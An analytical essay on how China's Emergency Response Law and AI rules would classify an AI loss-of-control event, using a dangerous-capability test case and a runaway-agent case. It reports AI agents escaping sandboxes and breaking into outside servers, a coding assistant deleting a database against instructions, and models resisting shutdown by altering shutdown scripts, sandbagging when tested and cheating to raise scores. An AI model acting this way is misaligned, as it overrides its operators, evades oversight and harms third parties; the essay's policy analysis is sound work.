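# How an AI loss-of-control event would be classified under China's four emergency categories

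## What are China's four emergency categories, and what counts as an AI losing control?

China deals with floods, factory explosions, epidemics and riots under one general statute, the Emergency Response Law. The national legislature passed it in 2007 and revised it in June 2024, with the changes taking effect on 1 November 2024. Covid-19 prompted the revision, but the changes apply to every type of emergency, as *June 2024*, an issue of a newsletter on the Chinese legislature, points out (Changhao, 2024).

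The law sorts emergencies into four categories. The category determines which central department leads the response, how public warnings work and which powers local governments can use. The four categories have been in the law since it was first passed, and none of their names mentions AI. Legislators designed them with other events in mind. Whether an AI system that escaped its developer's control would fit one of them, and which one, depends first on what the law means by an emergency and then on what losing control means.

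### What the law treats as an emergency

Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's statute *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024) defines an emergency (突发事件, literally a "sudden event") as a natural disaster, an accident or disaster, a public health event or a social security incident that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and needs emergency measures in response.

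Suddenness is the vaguest part of the definition, because the law does not define how fast an event must develop to count as sudden. The word cannot mean instantaneous, though, since droughts count as natural disasters and build up over months.

Article 2 requires serious social harm, but it also covers events that only "may cause" such harm, and it sets no figure for deaths or losses. Article 1 gives some idea of the interests at stake, which are life and property, national security, public safety, the environment and social order. Article 3 grades natural disasters, accidents and public health events by harm and reach into four levels, from "particularly major" to "general". County governments handle the general ones, according to *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (Gong, 2025), an explainer from the state broadcaster CGTN. An event can therefore count as an emergency in Chinese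 law even if it is fairly local and well short of a catastrophe.

The event must also need emergency measures. On a natural reading, this excludes a fault that a company's engineers can repair in their ordinary work, or that a regulator can settle with a routine order, however bad the outcome might have been. The law gives no examples, so whether a serious problem needs emergency handling is a matter of judgement.

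Finally, the event has to belong to one of the four categories. The statute has no category for "other emergencies", so an event that fits none of the four is not an emergency under it.

The law defines an emergency and sets out duties and powers, and Article 28 requires every emergency plan to follow it. The National Emergency Response Plan (the National Plan) sets the general arrangements for the whole country. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in February 2025. Special and departmental plans give the details for particular kinds of emergency.

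### What belongs in each category

Section 1.3 of the National Plan repeats the Article 2 definition and lists what each category includes. The table follows the Chinese text of the plan as published by Xinhua, the state news agency, in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

| Category | Main contents | How the list ends |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters (自然灾害) | Floods and droughts; weather, earthquake, geological, marine and biological disasters; forest and grassland fires | "and so on" |
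| Accidents and disasters (事故灾难) | Work-safety accidents in industry, mining and commerce; transport accidents; oil spills at sea; accidents with public facilities and equipment; nuclear accidents; fires; environmental, cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents | "and so on" |
| Public health events (公共卫生事件) | Epidemics; group illnesses of unknown cause; mass poisonings; food and drug safety incidents; animal epidemics | Other events that seriously affect the public's life and health |
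| Social security incidents (社会安全事件) | Criminal cases; terrorist, mass, ethnic and religious incidents; financial and foreign-related incidents | Other sudden events that affect market or social stability |

The number of categories is fixed, but each list opens with the words "mainly includes" and is open-ended. An AI event therefore does not need to be named to fall into a category, but it does need to resemble the events already listed. The second category has the most varied list, which includes cybersecurity incidents, fires and nuclear accidents. The plan also includes a warning that the categories often overlap and that one event can set off another.

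The natural disaster category doesn't fit because it covers only natural processes, and AI systems are built and run by people. The public health category is only a little closer. If someone used a model to help make a pathogen and an outbreak followed, the authorities would classify the outbreak as a public health event, but that classification would apply to the disease and not the model.

The fourth category, 社会安全事件, means something like "incidents that threaten the security of society", with 安全 meaning safety or security. The literal translation, "social security incidents", misleads English readers because it suggests pensions and unemployment benefit, for which Chinese has a separate term, 社会保障. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese official documents in English, uses the literal translation and glosses "mass incidents" as large-scale protests or unrest. An English version of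 the statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), uses "public security incidents" instead. That is easier to read, but readers may associate it with the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, and the category is wider than police work because it includes financial shocks.

The articles on this category are clearly about conflict and public order. Article 34 requires local officials to mediate disputes that might grow into such incidents. Article 74 lets governments separate people who are fighting with weapons, check identity papers and put cordons around state organs, broadcasters and embassies.

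### What losing control means

Writers on AI use "loss of control" for events of very different scale. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this stricter definition.

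A coding assistant wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that this would count as loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It would not count under the Safety Report's wording, because control was easy to regain.

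Their own answer is to speak of degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave them three bands:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.
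- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers the maximal and permanent case, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues place the border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, though they describe all their boundaries as inexact. They started from a 2011 United States government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation.

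The scheme is useful, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes because the scenarios in the literature said little about persistence. As a result, an incident that has done little damage so far but resists every attempt to stop it has no clear place on their chart. An official might have to classify such an incident under Article 2, which counts possible harm as well as actual harm.

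Chinese regulators describe loss of control mostly by how the AI behaves. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, mentions models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their testers or refuse users' instructions. It sets no threshold of damage for these behaviours. One of its principles is that AI should always remain under human control.

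A definition for use with Chinese law should include events far short of catastrophe, because the law covers events small enough for a county government to manage. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The wiped database meets the first condition but not the second. The definition covers all of Bounded loss of control, but only those Deviation events that cannot be fixed quickly. It does not require harm, which is a separate part of the Article 2 test, and it does not depend on what the system was "trying" to do.

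### The capability case

Two hypothetical events, each close to things that have happened, can be used to test the legal wording. In the first, the capability case, a company in China is testing a newly trained model before release for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or in work with pathogens. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer usually decides in advance what to test, which result should trigger a stronger response and what safeguards will then apply. The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 is a Chinese version of this arrangement, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" marking unacceptable risk.

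Suppose the company's tests show that the model can plan and complete an attack on a well-defended computer network with no human help, and that this crosses a red line. The model exists only on the company's servers, and it did what the testers told it to do inside a closed environment. Nobody outside the company has been harmed or knows about the result.

The finding is made on a particular day, although the ability grew over weeks of training. The potential harm is large, but no harm has occurred. The company can switch the model off whenever it likes, so by the definition above it has not lost control, but the ability is one ingredient of a later loss of control. Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as the point at which an advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission that a single malfunction would cause a loss of control. The company's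 model has the capability but so far lacks the access and the permission.

The case is plausible. Zhang and colleagues report that a government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two high risk. One worry was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

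The case would be more pressing if the company had published the model's weights, the files that hold the trained model, before it ran the test, because it could not then recall them. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and experts cited in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) warn that others can modify and redistribute these models with little oversight.

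### The runaway case

The second event has a closer precedent. In July 2026, an agent (a system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools) running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". TC260's framework describes the same pattern, in which models exploited flaws or misconfigurations to raise their test scores and ended up inside real outside systems. Chinese models have escaped test environments too. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at the British AI Security Institute in August.

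In the runaway case, a Chinese company gives an agent a hard security exercise inside a sandbox. The agent finds a misconfiguration, reaches the internet and breaks into the servers of two other organisations to look for the exercise's solution. It copies files from those servers and installs its own programs on them. The company notices some hours later and shuts down its own machines. But the agent runs on an open-weight model that other firms also host, so the programs it left behind keep working with those copies. The company cannot tell how many there are. One of the two organisations has to take its service offline.

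Both conditions for loss of control hold here because the agent is acting outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. On the legal side, the onset is sudden by any reading. Some harm has occurred, namely the intrusion, the copied data and the interrupted service, and nobody yet knows how far it will go. No person ordered or wanted the break-in, though the company chose to run the test and left the gap in the sandbox.

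Not everyone would call the agent in the July intrusion a "runaway". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, said it had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete its task. That is a fair description, but the event still meets the definition, because an agent that cheats its way into a stranger's server is outside its operators' direction whatever led it there. The agent's motive does make the event harder to label. Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into adversarial cases, where a system intentionally works to undermine human control, and accidental ones, where the cause is structural, such as many systems interacting faster than people can follow. An agent that breaks into a company to complete an assigned task fits neither description well. Chinese officials would have similar difficulty choosing between the category that covers accidents and the one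 that covers crimes.

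## Do China's emergency plans and AI rules already mention AI emergencies?

The National Plan mentions AI once. Section 3.2.1 lists what local authorities and government departments should monitor, and the last item is 人工智能安全, which can mean AI safety or AI security. The lists of emergency types in section 1.3 do not include it, so the plan leaves open what kind of emergency an AI incident would be.

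Party leaders and regulators have described AI risks at greater length in other texts, and some of these cover loss of control in detail. Few of the texts are binding, and none adds AI to the lists in section 1.3.

### The entry in the monitoring list

The National Plan includes AI security in its monitoring list, which also covers weather, water, earthquakes, forests, hazardous sites, critical infrastructure, traffic, the movement of people, infectious diseases, plant pests, food and drug safety, unusual financial movements and network data security. The monitoring is meant to find early signs of anything that might cause an emergency, and to propose warnings and countermeasures.

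Some of these items, such as traffic and the whereabouts of people, are ordinary conditions that officials watch because they could lead to an emergency. The AI entry therefore shows that the drafters saw AI as a possible source of emergencies, but not that they saw an AI incident as a separate type of emergency.

Network data security comes just before AI in the monitoring list, and the drafters also named data security incidents in section 1.3, among accidents and disasters. They named AI only in the monitoring list. They may have assumed that an AI incident would count as a cyber incident or some other listed type, or they may not have settled the question.

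Because the lists in section 1.3 are open-ended, the omission of AI events doesn't put them outside the law, but officials would have to classify an AI event fairly early. They could begin monitoring before deciding the type of danger, but the plan provides colour-coded public warnings only for natural disasters, accidents and public health events. Before issuing one about an AI system, they would have to place the danger in one of those three categories.

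The capability case fits the monitoring list better than the other example does, because the company's test result is the kind of early sign that officials are supposed to look for. But the monitoring duty applies to public bodies, and only the company knows the result.

### The comparison with earthquakes and epidemics

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same entry. They write that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters", noting that the list also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. By this they mean harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, which they put in a footnote at a minimum of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

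The plan does not classify AI incidents in the legal sense, because AI does not appear in section 1.3, where the plan classifies emergencies. The monitoring list does include AI, but the entry reads only "AI security", with no word for "incidents". The list is also a poor guide to scale, since it includes plant pests and traffic as well as earthquakes.

Section 1.2 does give this reading some support. It says the plan applies to the central leadership's handling of "particularly major" emergencies, the top level, and serves as guidance for everything else, so the drafters clearly had very serious events in mind. But the monitoring duty belongs to every locality and department, and it covers early signs of any emergency, including small local ones. Section 1.2 is therefore not enough to show that the drafters judged an item on the monitoring list to be potentially catastrophic.

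A Politburo study session held on 28 February 2025, three days after the plan's release, is better evidence for their view. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, met to discuss building a safer China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, work safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity under "public security", and called for preventing trouble in all these fields before it starts.

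"Public security" here is a broad policy heading, not another name for the fourth category of the Emergency Response Law. It also covers disaster prevention and food safety, which belong to the law's first and third categories. Concordia AI reads the two documents more cautiously than Zhang and colleagues do, as signs that AI is becoming part of emergency planning and that more concrete measures may follow. The evidence supports only this cautious reading. Zhang and colleagues' main proposal, that developers should adopt safety policies with set thresholds, does not depend on the stronger one.

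### What the leadership asked for, and the 2026 five-year plan

Two months later the Politburo held another study session, this time on AI. Zhang and colleagues report that Xi Jinping called on the country to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. The wording is close to that of the Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of an emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Xi's three systems correspond to the second and third phases.

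The April statement is the clearest sign that China's leaders expect AI emergencies of some kind. Its instruction to build new systems suggests that they did not think existing arrangements were enough. It does not specify which category these emergencies would fall under or which department would run the systems.

In June 2026 the State Council (2026) published its Plan for Developing a Modern Emergency Response System During the 15th Five-Year Plan Period, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes five main tasks and 17 key projects, all concerned with workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief. Neither this article nor Xinhua's Chinese summary, which has the same content, mentions AI as a risk.

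The plan includes AI as a tool. The People's Daily commentary *路线图来了！未来5年现代化应急体系这样建* (Liu, 2026) describes plans to build large models for emergency management, which officials would use to assess risks, speed up warnings and direct responses. The dangers it names are typhoons, floods, earthquakes, mines, chemicals, fireworks, electric bicycles and power banks.

Officials took the same position in October 2026, when the Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM), which handles work safety and natural disasters, held a press conference on the plan with the fire, mine and earthquake services. According to Xinhua, the new fields of risk that the fire service's spokesman named were new energy, new materials, very tall buildings and complex underground spaces.

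Summaries and press conferences leave things out, so the five-year plan could still mention AI risk in passing. Even if it doesn't, that would prove little about classification. The same accounts also omit cybersecurity incidents, which the National Plan expressly counts as emergencies. The five-year plan mostly covers the MEM's work, and a different body handles cyber incidents. The five-year plan's contents do suggest that, more than a year after the Politburo session, AI risk was not among the priorities of the ministry that runs most of China's emergency system.

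### Loss of control in the three versions of TC260's Framework

The fullest official descriptions of AI loss of control come from TC260, which has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of control as a possibility for the distant future. According to The Straits Times' summary, TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

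In version 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 kept this scenario and added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence could cause it. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

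Version 2.0 also included countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe an appendix under which people should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system, and a proposal for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. They doubt that these concerns will displace the Party's main interest in AI regulation, controlling politically sensitive content, but see the added attention to loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for large-scale risks.

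In version 3.0, published in September 2026, TC260 no longer presents loss of control only as a scenario. The preface contains a warning that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its development may outrun human foresight and control. The governing principle now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk. TC260 also describes things that models have already done, and spreads the subject over three classes of risk:

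- **Inherent risks** are flaws in the model and the technology around it. The entry on "behaviour departing from expectations" belongs here. TC260 cites reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to and altered or disabled the shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed that they were being tested.
- **Application risks** arise in use. They include self-directed cyberattacks by agents. They also include robots and other physical machines: if one unit in a warehouse, a vehicle network or a production line gets out of control, the fault can spread to the rest and cause a chain of accidents.
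- **Derivative risks** are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 puts the possibility of AI escaping human control in this class.

The phrase "escaping human control" appears under social effects, but much of the behaviour that would make up such an escape appears under the other two classes, so a runaway AI would involve all three.

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from, while the law sorts events by type, so these classes don't correspond directly to the emergency categories. Flaws in the model, for instance, don't necessarily belong under accidents, or social effects under social security incidents. The law grades an event by its harm and reach, whereas TC260 grades an AI system by its setting, its level of intelligence and how widely people use it, all of which can be known before anything goes wrong.

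In principle 1.5 of version 3.0, the committee that works under China's AI regulator also calls for building up laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. Xi asked for the last three in April 2025, and seventeen months later the committee still described them as something to build.

### "Operational loss of control" in the agent guidelines

In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning body) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines chiefly as a way to encourage the orderly growth of agents as products and services.

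The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

The drafters had no settled definition of "AI loss of control" to rely on. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, found no definition of the term in Chinese writing. According to the paper, "loss of control" in ordinary Chinese means both that a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes and that people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

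Data poisoning and system vulnerabilities are everyday engineering problems, and an instruction to block and recover makes sense only if developers can usually regain control. "Operational loss of control" is therefore most naturally read in the first sense of the word, as an agent in use that stops behaving as its developer and user intended. That is much less serious than the takeover TC260 imagined in 2024, but broader than the definition used here, since it would include an agent that someone stops at once. In the runaway case, the company's agent would fit this reading from the moment it left the sandbox, and would still fit it after the programs it left behind had put it beyond the company's reach.

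### Which of these texts bind

| Text | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Law |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended October 2025) | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Law |
| National Plan (February 2025) | Party Central Committee and State Council | Binds Party and government bodies |
| Statements at Politburo sessions (2025) | Party leadership | Political direction, without legal force of its own |
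| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | CAC and two other central bodies | Policy document, below the level of law or ministry regulation |
| Five-year plan (June 2026) | State Council | Binds government bodies, with some compulsory targets |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | TC260 | Guidance |

Under the National Plan, officials can face discipline if they fail to draw up emergency plans or rehearse them. Of the statutes discussed here, only the amended Cybersecurity Law has new wording on AI risk. Zhang and colleagues report that this wording concerns risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. Like the National Plan's entry, it deals mainly with the period before an emergency.

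The Framework matters in practice even though it is not compulsory. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can measure companies against it. It also leads to formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this sort of guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

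An official classifying the runaway case today could use the Framework to describe what the agent had done, but would have to rely on the general wording of the Emergency Response Law and the National Plan to decide whether it was an emergency and, if so, which category it belonged to.

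## Is the discovery of a dangerous capability an emergency at all?

In the capability case, a developer learns from its own tests that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, but nobody has used the ability on a real target. Under the Emergency Response Law, this is probably a hidden danger (隐患), a known condition that could lead to an emergency, rather than an emergency itself. The texts also offer real support for treating it as an emergency, and the choice determines whether the state mounts an emergency response or the company only has to remove a hazard.

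### The argument that it is an emergency

Article 2 covers events that "may cause" serious social harm, so officials do not have to wait for damage. A model that can attack networks without human help could clearly cause such harm, and the definition sets no minimum probability.

Other provisions favour early action. Article 5 puts prevention first. Under the National Plan, local authorities must immediately report anything that may grow into a major emergency, whatever its current grade. They must also raise the response level decisively for low-probability, high-risk extreme events, and they may start an emergency response once they judge that an emergency is about to happen. An official who knew these passages would hesitate to treat a crossed red line as routine.

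The word "sudden" is less of an obstacle than it seems, because slow events such as droughts also qualify as emergencies. The company also learned of the ability on a single day, so the discovery itself could count as the sudden event.

### Why the wording points the other way

In Article 2, "may" applies to the harm, not the event. The article describes an event that has already happened and could still cause serious damage, such as a tanker running aground with its oil still on board. When a dangerous capability is discovered, no comparable event has happened.

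The National People's Congress Standing Committee used different wording for emergencies that might still happen. Article 35 refers to emergencies that may occur in an organisation, Article 60 to abnormal situations in which one may occur, and Article 62 to the hidden dangers of emergencies. These phrases would be mostly redundant if every worrying sign already counted as an emergency.

The discovery also fits poorly with the requirement that an event need emergency measures. The company can withhold the model, limit staff access, secure the weights or delete them, and a regulator can order any of these steps under its ordinary powers. The rescue teams and cordons that the law provides for emergencies would not help contain a model stored on the company's own servers.

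Triggering an emergency response every time a red line is crossed would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

The case for emergency measures is stronger if the company published the weights before it ran the test, although it is hard to name a measure that would recall copies from other people's computers. Even then, an attack has become more likely but has not taken place, and under the law a rising likelihood is grounds for a warning.

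### What follows if it is a hidden danger

A hidden danger is still within the law, because Article 2 extends the statute to prevention and monitoring. Five articles matter most here.

| Article | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Local governments | Survey, register, assess and inspect sources of danger; county governments also order precautions |
| 35 | Every organisation | Regularly identify its own sources of danger, remove hidden dangers promptly, report possible emergencies and its precautions |
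| 60 | Any organisation or person | Immediately report an abnormal situation in which an emergency may occur |
| 62 | Local governments from county level up | Pool information on hidden dangers, consult experts where necessary, estimate likelihood and impact, and report upward at once if a major emergency seems possible |
| 96 | Local government departments | Punish an organisation that left a known hidden danger uncorrected, if an emergency of at least the third of the four grades followed |

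This sequence makes sense for a dangerous capability. The company would secure the model and tell the authorities, who would bring in experts and report the matter to higher levels of government if the experts thought a major attack was possible. But the drafters had physical hazards in mind, and several parts of the sequence don't fit a dangerous capability well.

The reporting duty in Article 35 applies "according to provisions", so it depends on more detailed rules. The Chinese AI rules that Zhang and colleagues survey mainly target harmful content and security incidents, not catastrophic risks. Article 60 has no such qualifier, so it is the firmer basis for a duty to report. A company could still argue that a result its testers set out to obtain is not an "abnormal situation", but that argument is weaker if the company had set a red line beforehand and the model crossed it.

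Article 36 imposes heavier duties, including specific emergency plans and searches for hidden dangers, on mines, smelters, builders and firms that handle explosives, dangerous chemicals or radioactive material. It does not list AI developers. Article 33 also requires governments to publish the sources of danger that they register. This makes sense for a chemical store next to a school, but publicly listing an unreleased model would help thieves find it.

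The penalties in Article 96 are modest. Departments can close the business or suspend its licence, and can also fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases. These penalties apply only if an emergency followed, so a developer that ignored its test result but avoided an emergency by luck would not be penalised under this article.

### The warning system and its gap

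The law provides for a warning period between a hidden danger and an emergency. Articles 63 to 67 provide for four levels of public warning, from blue through yellow and orange to red. Local governments issue one when an emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. They must state its category and level, when it starts, which area it may affect and what people should do.

A blue or yellow warning leads governments to activate their emergency plans, step up monitoring and publish advice. Under an orange or red warning, they can also put rescue teams on standby, guard key sites, keep communications and power running, evacuate people, and close places at risk. None of the listed measures is about software, although a catch-all allows other protective measures that laws and regulations provide for.

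These warnings exist only for the first three categories. For social security incidents, Article 69 instead requires local governments to report to the next level up, or directly to a higher level if necessary. The reason is not stated in the law, but one plausible reason is that a public alert about a coming riot could draw people to it.

The officials in the capability case would therefore have to choose a category before anything had happened. If they expect a network intrusion, they can treat it as a cybersecurity incident, which the National Plan lists under accidents, and issue a coloured warning. If they expect criminals or terrorists to get hold of the model, the same test result points to the fourth category, where they can only report upward. Nobody yet knows who would misuse the model, or whether it would do damage on its own. Officials therefore have a reason to choose the category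 according to whether they want to alert the public.

Article 69 does not stop the police or a regulator from publishing advice about a threat, but the measures in Articles 66 and 67 are not available unless a warning period is declared.

A coloured warning would not help much while the model is still on the company's servers. The public could do little with it, and the format suits events with a place and a starting time, such as typhoons. A confidential notice to the people who run important networks would be more useful. Health officials already have something similar for disease. The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration's trial measures of July 2025 separate advice to the public from alerts to the departments, regions and hospitals concerned, and from recommendations to the government. The nearest equivalent in the Emergency Response Law is Article 62, which requires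 a local government that foresees a major emergency to notify higher-level departments, the local garrison and neighbouring areas that might be affected.

### If the model can help make a pathogen

For dangerous capabilities in biology, the risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has a red line for models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, it prescribes tests with standard question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Officials would therefore be judging the risk of misuse from test scores, which are only indirect evidence that a novice could make anything dangerous.

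This case seems to fall outside the public health category, the most obvious candidate, because a test result has made nobody ill. The Public Health Emergency Response Law, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed in September 2025 and which took effect that November, follows the general definition of an emergency but lists major epidemics, group illnesses of unknown cause, mass poisonings and other events that seriously affect the public's life and health. Under the trial measures on disease warnings, the trigger for a warning is likewise a disease that creates or may create a risk to public health.

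Article 18 of the health statute comes closer, since it requires organisations that manage or use a "risk source" capable of causing a public health emergency to take precautions and remove hidden dangers. The law does not define "risk source", but its response measures refer to sealing contaminated water supplies and goods, which suggests the term means physical things. Applying it to a model that gives instructions would be a stretch.

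A developer unsure what its test scores mean might still prefer this statute because it protects people who make mistaken reports. Anyone who discovers that a public health emergency may occur must report it immediately, and under Article 32 a person or organisation that reports one is not liable if investigators find there was none. The Emergency Response Law has no matching protection.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) is a better fit. It covers biotechnology research, the prevention of bioterrorism and "any other activity related to biosecurity". Training a general-purpose model is hardly biotechnology research, but a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen falls fairly easily under the prevention of bioterrorism, and the last category leaves room for doubtful cases.

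The threshold for action is also much lower. Under Article 15, the relevant departments must investigate and take necessary control measures when monitoring or a report indicates a possible biosecurity risk, even without a sudden event or serious harm. Article 17 provides for public warnings about major biosecurity risks, separately from the coloured levels. Officials could therefore act on the discovery of a dangerous biological capability without declaring an emergency or choosing among the four categories.

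### If the model can find and exploit software flaws

No equally broad statute covers the hacking version. The closest rules are the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in July 2021. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules worldwide, lists them as in force since 1 September 2021.

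A hardware or software supplier that learns of a suspected flaw in its product must check it immediately, assess the damage and arrange a repair. The supplier must report the flaw within two days to a platform run by MIIT, according to the law firms Han Kun and Garrigues. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, it must tell that supplier immediately. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, still lists the two-day deadline but applies it to network operators, not suppliers.

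The two-day deadline doesn't fit the capability case well, because the rules are about flaws and the company has discovered an ability to find them. If the model finds a real flaw in another firm's software during testing, the developer becomes an outside finder. The rules forbid finders to collect, sell or publish information about flaws illegally, but HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* shows that Article 6 only "encourages" them to tell the supplier. The supplier's two days start once it knows about the flaw. Nothing in this scheme requires the developer to report the model's ability to find more flaws.

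Even prompt reporting would help only if repairs followed. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, summarises an argument by the journalist Chang Che that China has become good at collecting software flaws but remains poor at fixing them on a large scale. Che cites a critical flaw in the web language PHP, which researchers found in August 2026 with an OpenAI model. A week after its disclosure, operators in the United States had patched more than a quarter of the services that might be vulnerable, while operators in China had patched 4%. This is one flaw, and the comparison does not explain the difference. Still, a model that finds flaws quickly is more dangerous where repairs are slow, and an official assessing likely harm under Article 62 would have to consider that.

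China has used the vulnerability system for an AI agent before. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security (2026) reported in its weekly bulletin that MIIT's vulnerability platform published a list of dos and don'ts on 11 March. The platform warned that intruders could reach company networks through office agents, and that using agents in finance could lead to mistaken trades or account takeovers. China's national computer emergency team added that the agent might misread a user's instructions and delete emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators also restricted the use of OpenClaw in state-owned firms and government agencies.

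The authorities thus issued warnings and restrictions without using the colour-coded system. This is a useful precedent for the discovery of a dangerous capability, but OpenClaw was already on many people's machines, and its weaknesses were partly ordinary security flaws. An unreleased model that is good at hacking has no users for the authorities to advise.

An October 2026 proposal targets the capability itself more directly. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, from EconoTimes (2026), reports that the commerce and science ministries want export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. It would not apply to a model that stays in China.

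### Thresholds and safeguards set in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose settling much of this before any test takes place. They want Chinese developers to set out their tests, thresholds and safeguards in written commitments known as frontier safety policies. Under these policies, if a model has a specified capability, the company must already have specified protections in place or hold the model back.

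They map the policies onto the first two of the four phases in the Emergency Response Law. They place setting thresholds and planning safeguards under prevention and preparedness, and repeated testing under monitoring and early warning. They compare the tests to the seismic monitoring that lets the China Earthquake Administration give early warning, and the approach as a whole to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

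The earthquake comparison is imperfect because a seismic reading shows that the ground is already moving, whereas a capability test shows what a model could do if someone asked it to or its controls failed. The building-code comparison is closer, and it supports treating a dangerous capability as a hidden danger. An inspector who finds a blocked fire exit orders the owner to clear it and does not call the fire brigade.

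A frontier safety policy would also clarify vague legal terms. Article 35 already requires every organisation to identify its sources of danger regularly and take precautions, and such a policy reasonably describes what that should mean for an AI developer. A published threshold would make it harder for a company to deny afterwards that a result was abnormal, and the planned safeguards would start without anyone first deciding on an emergency category.

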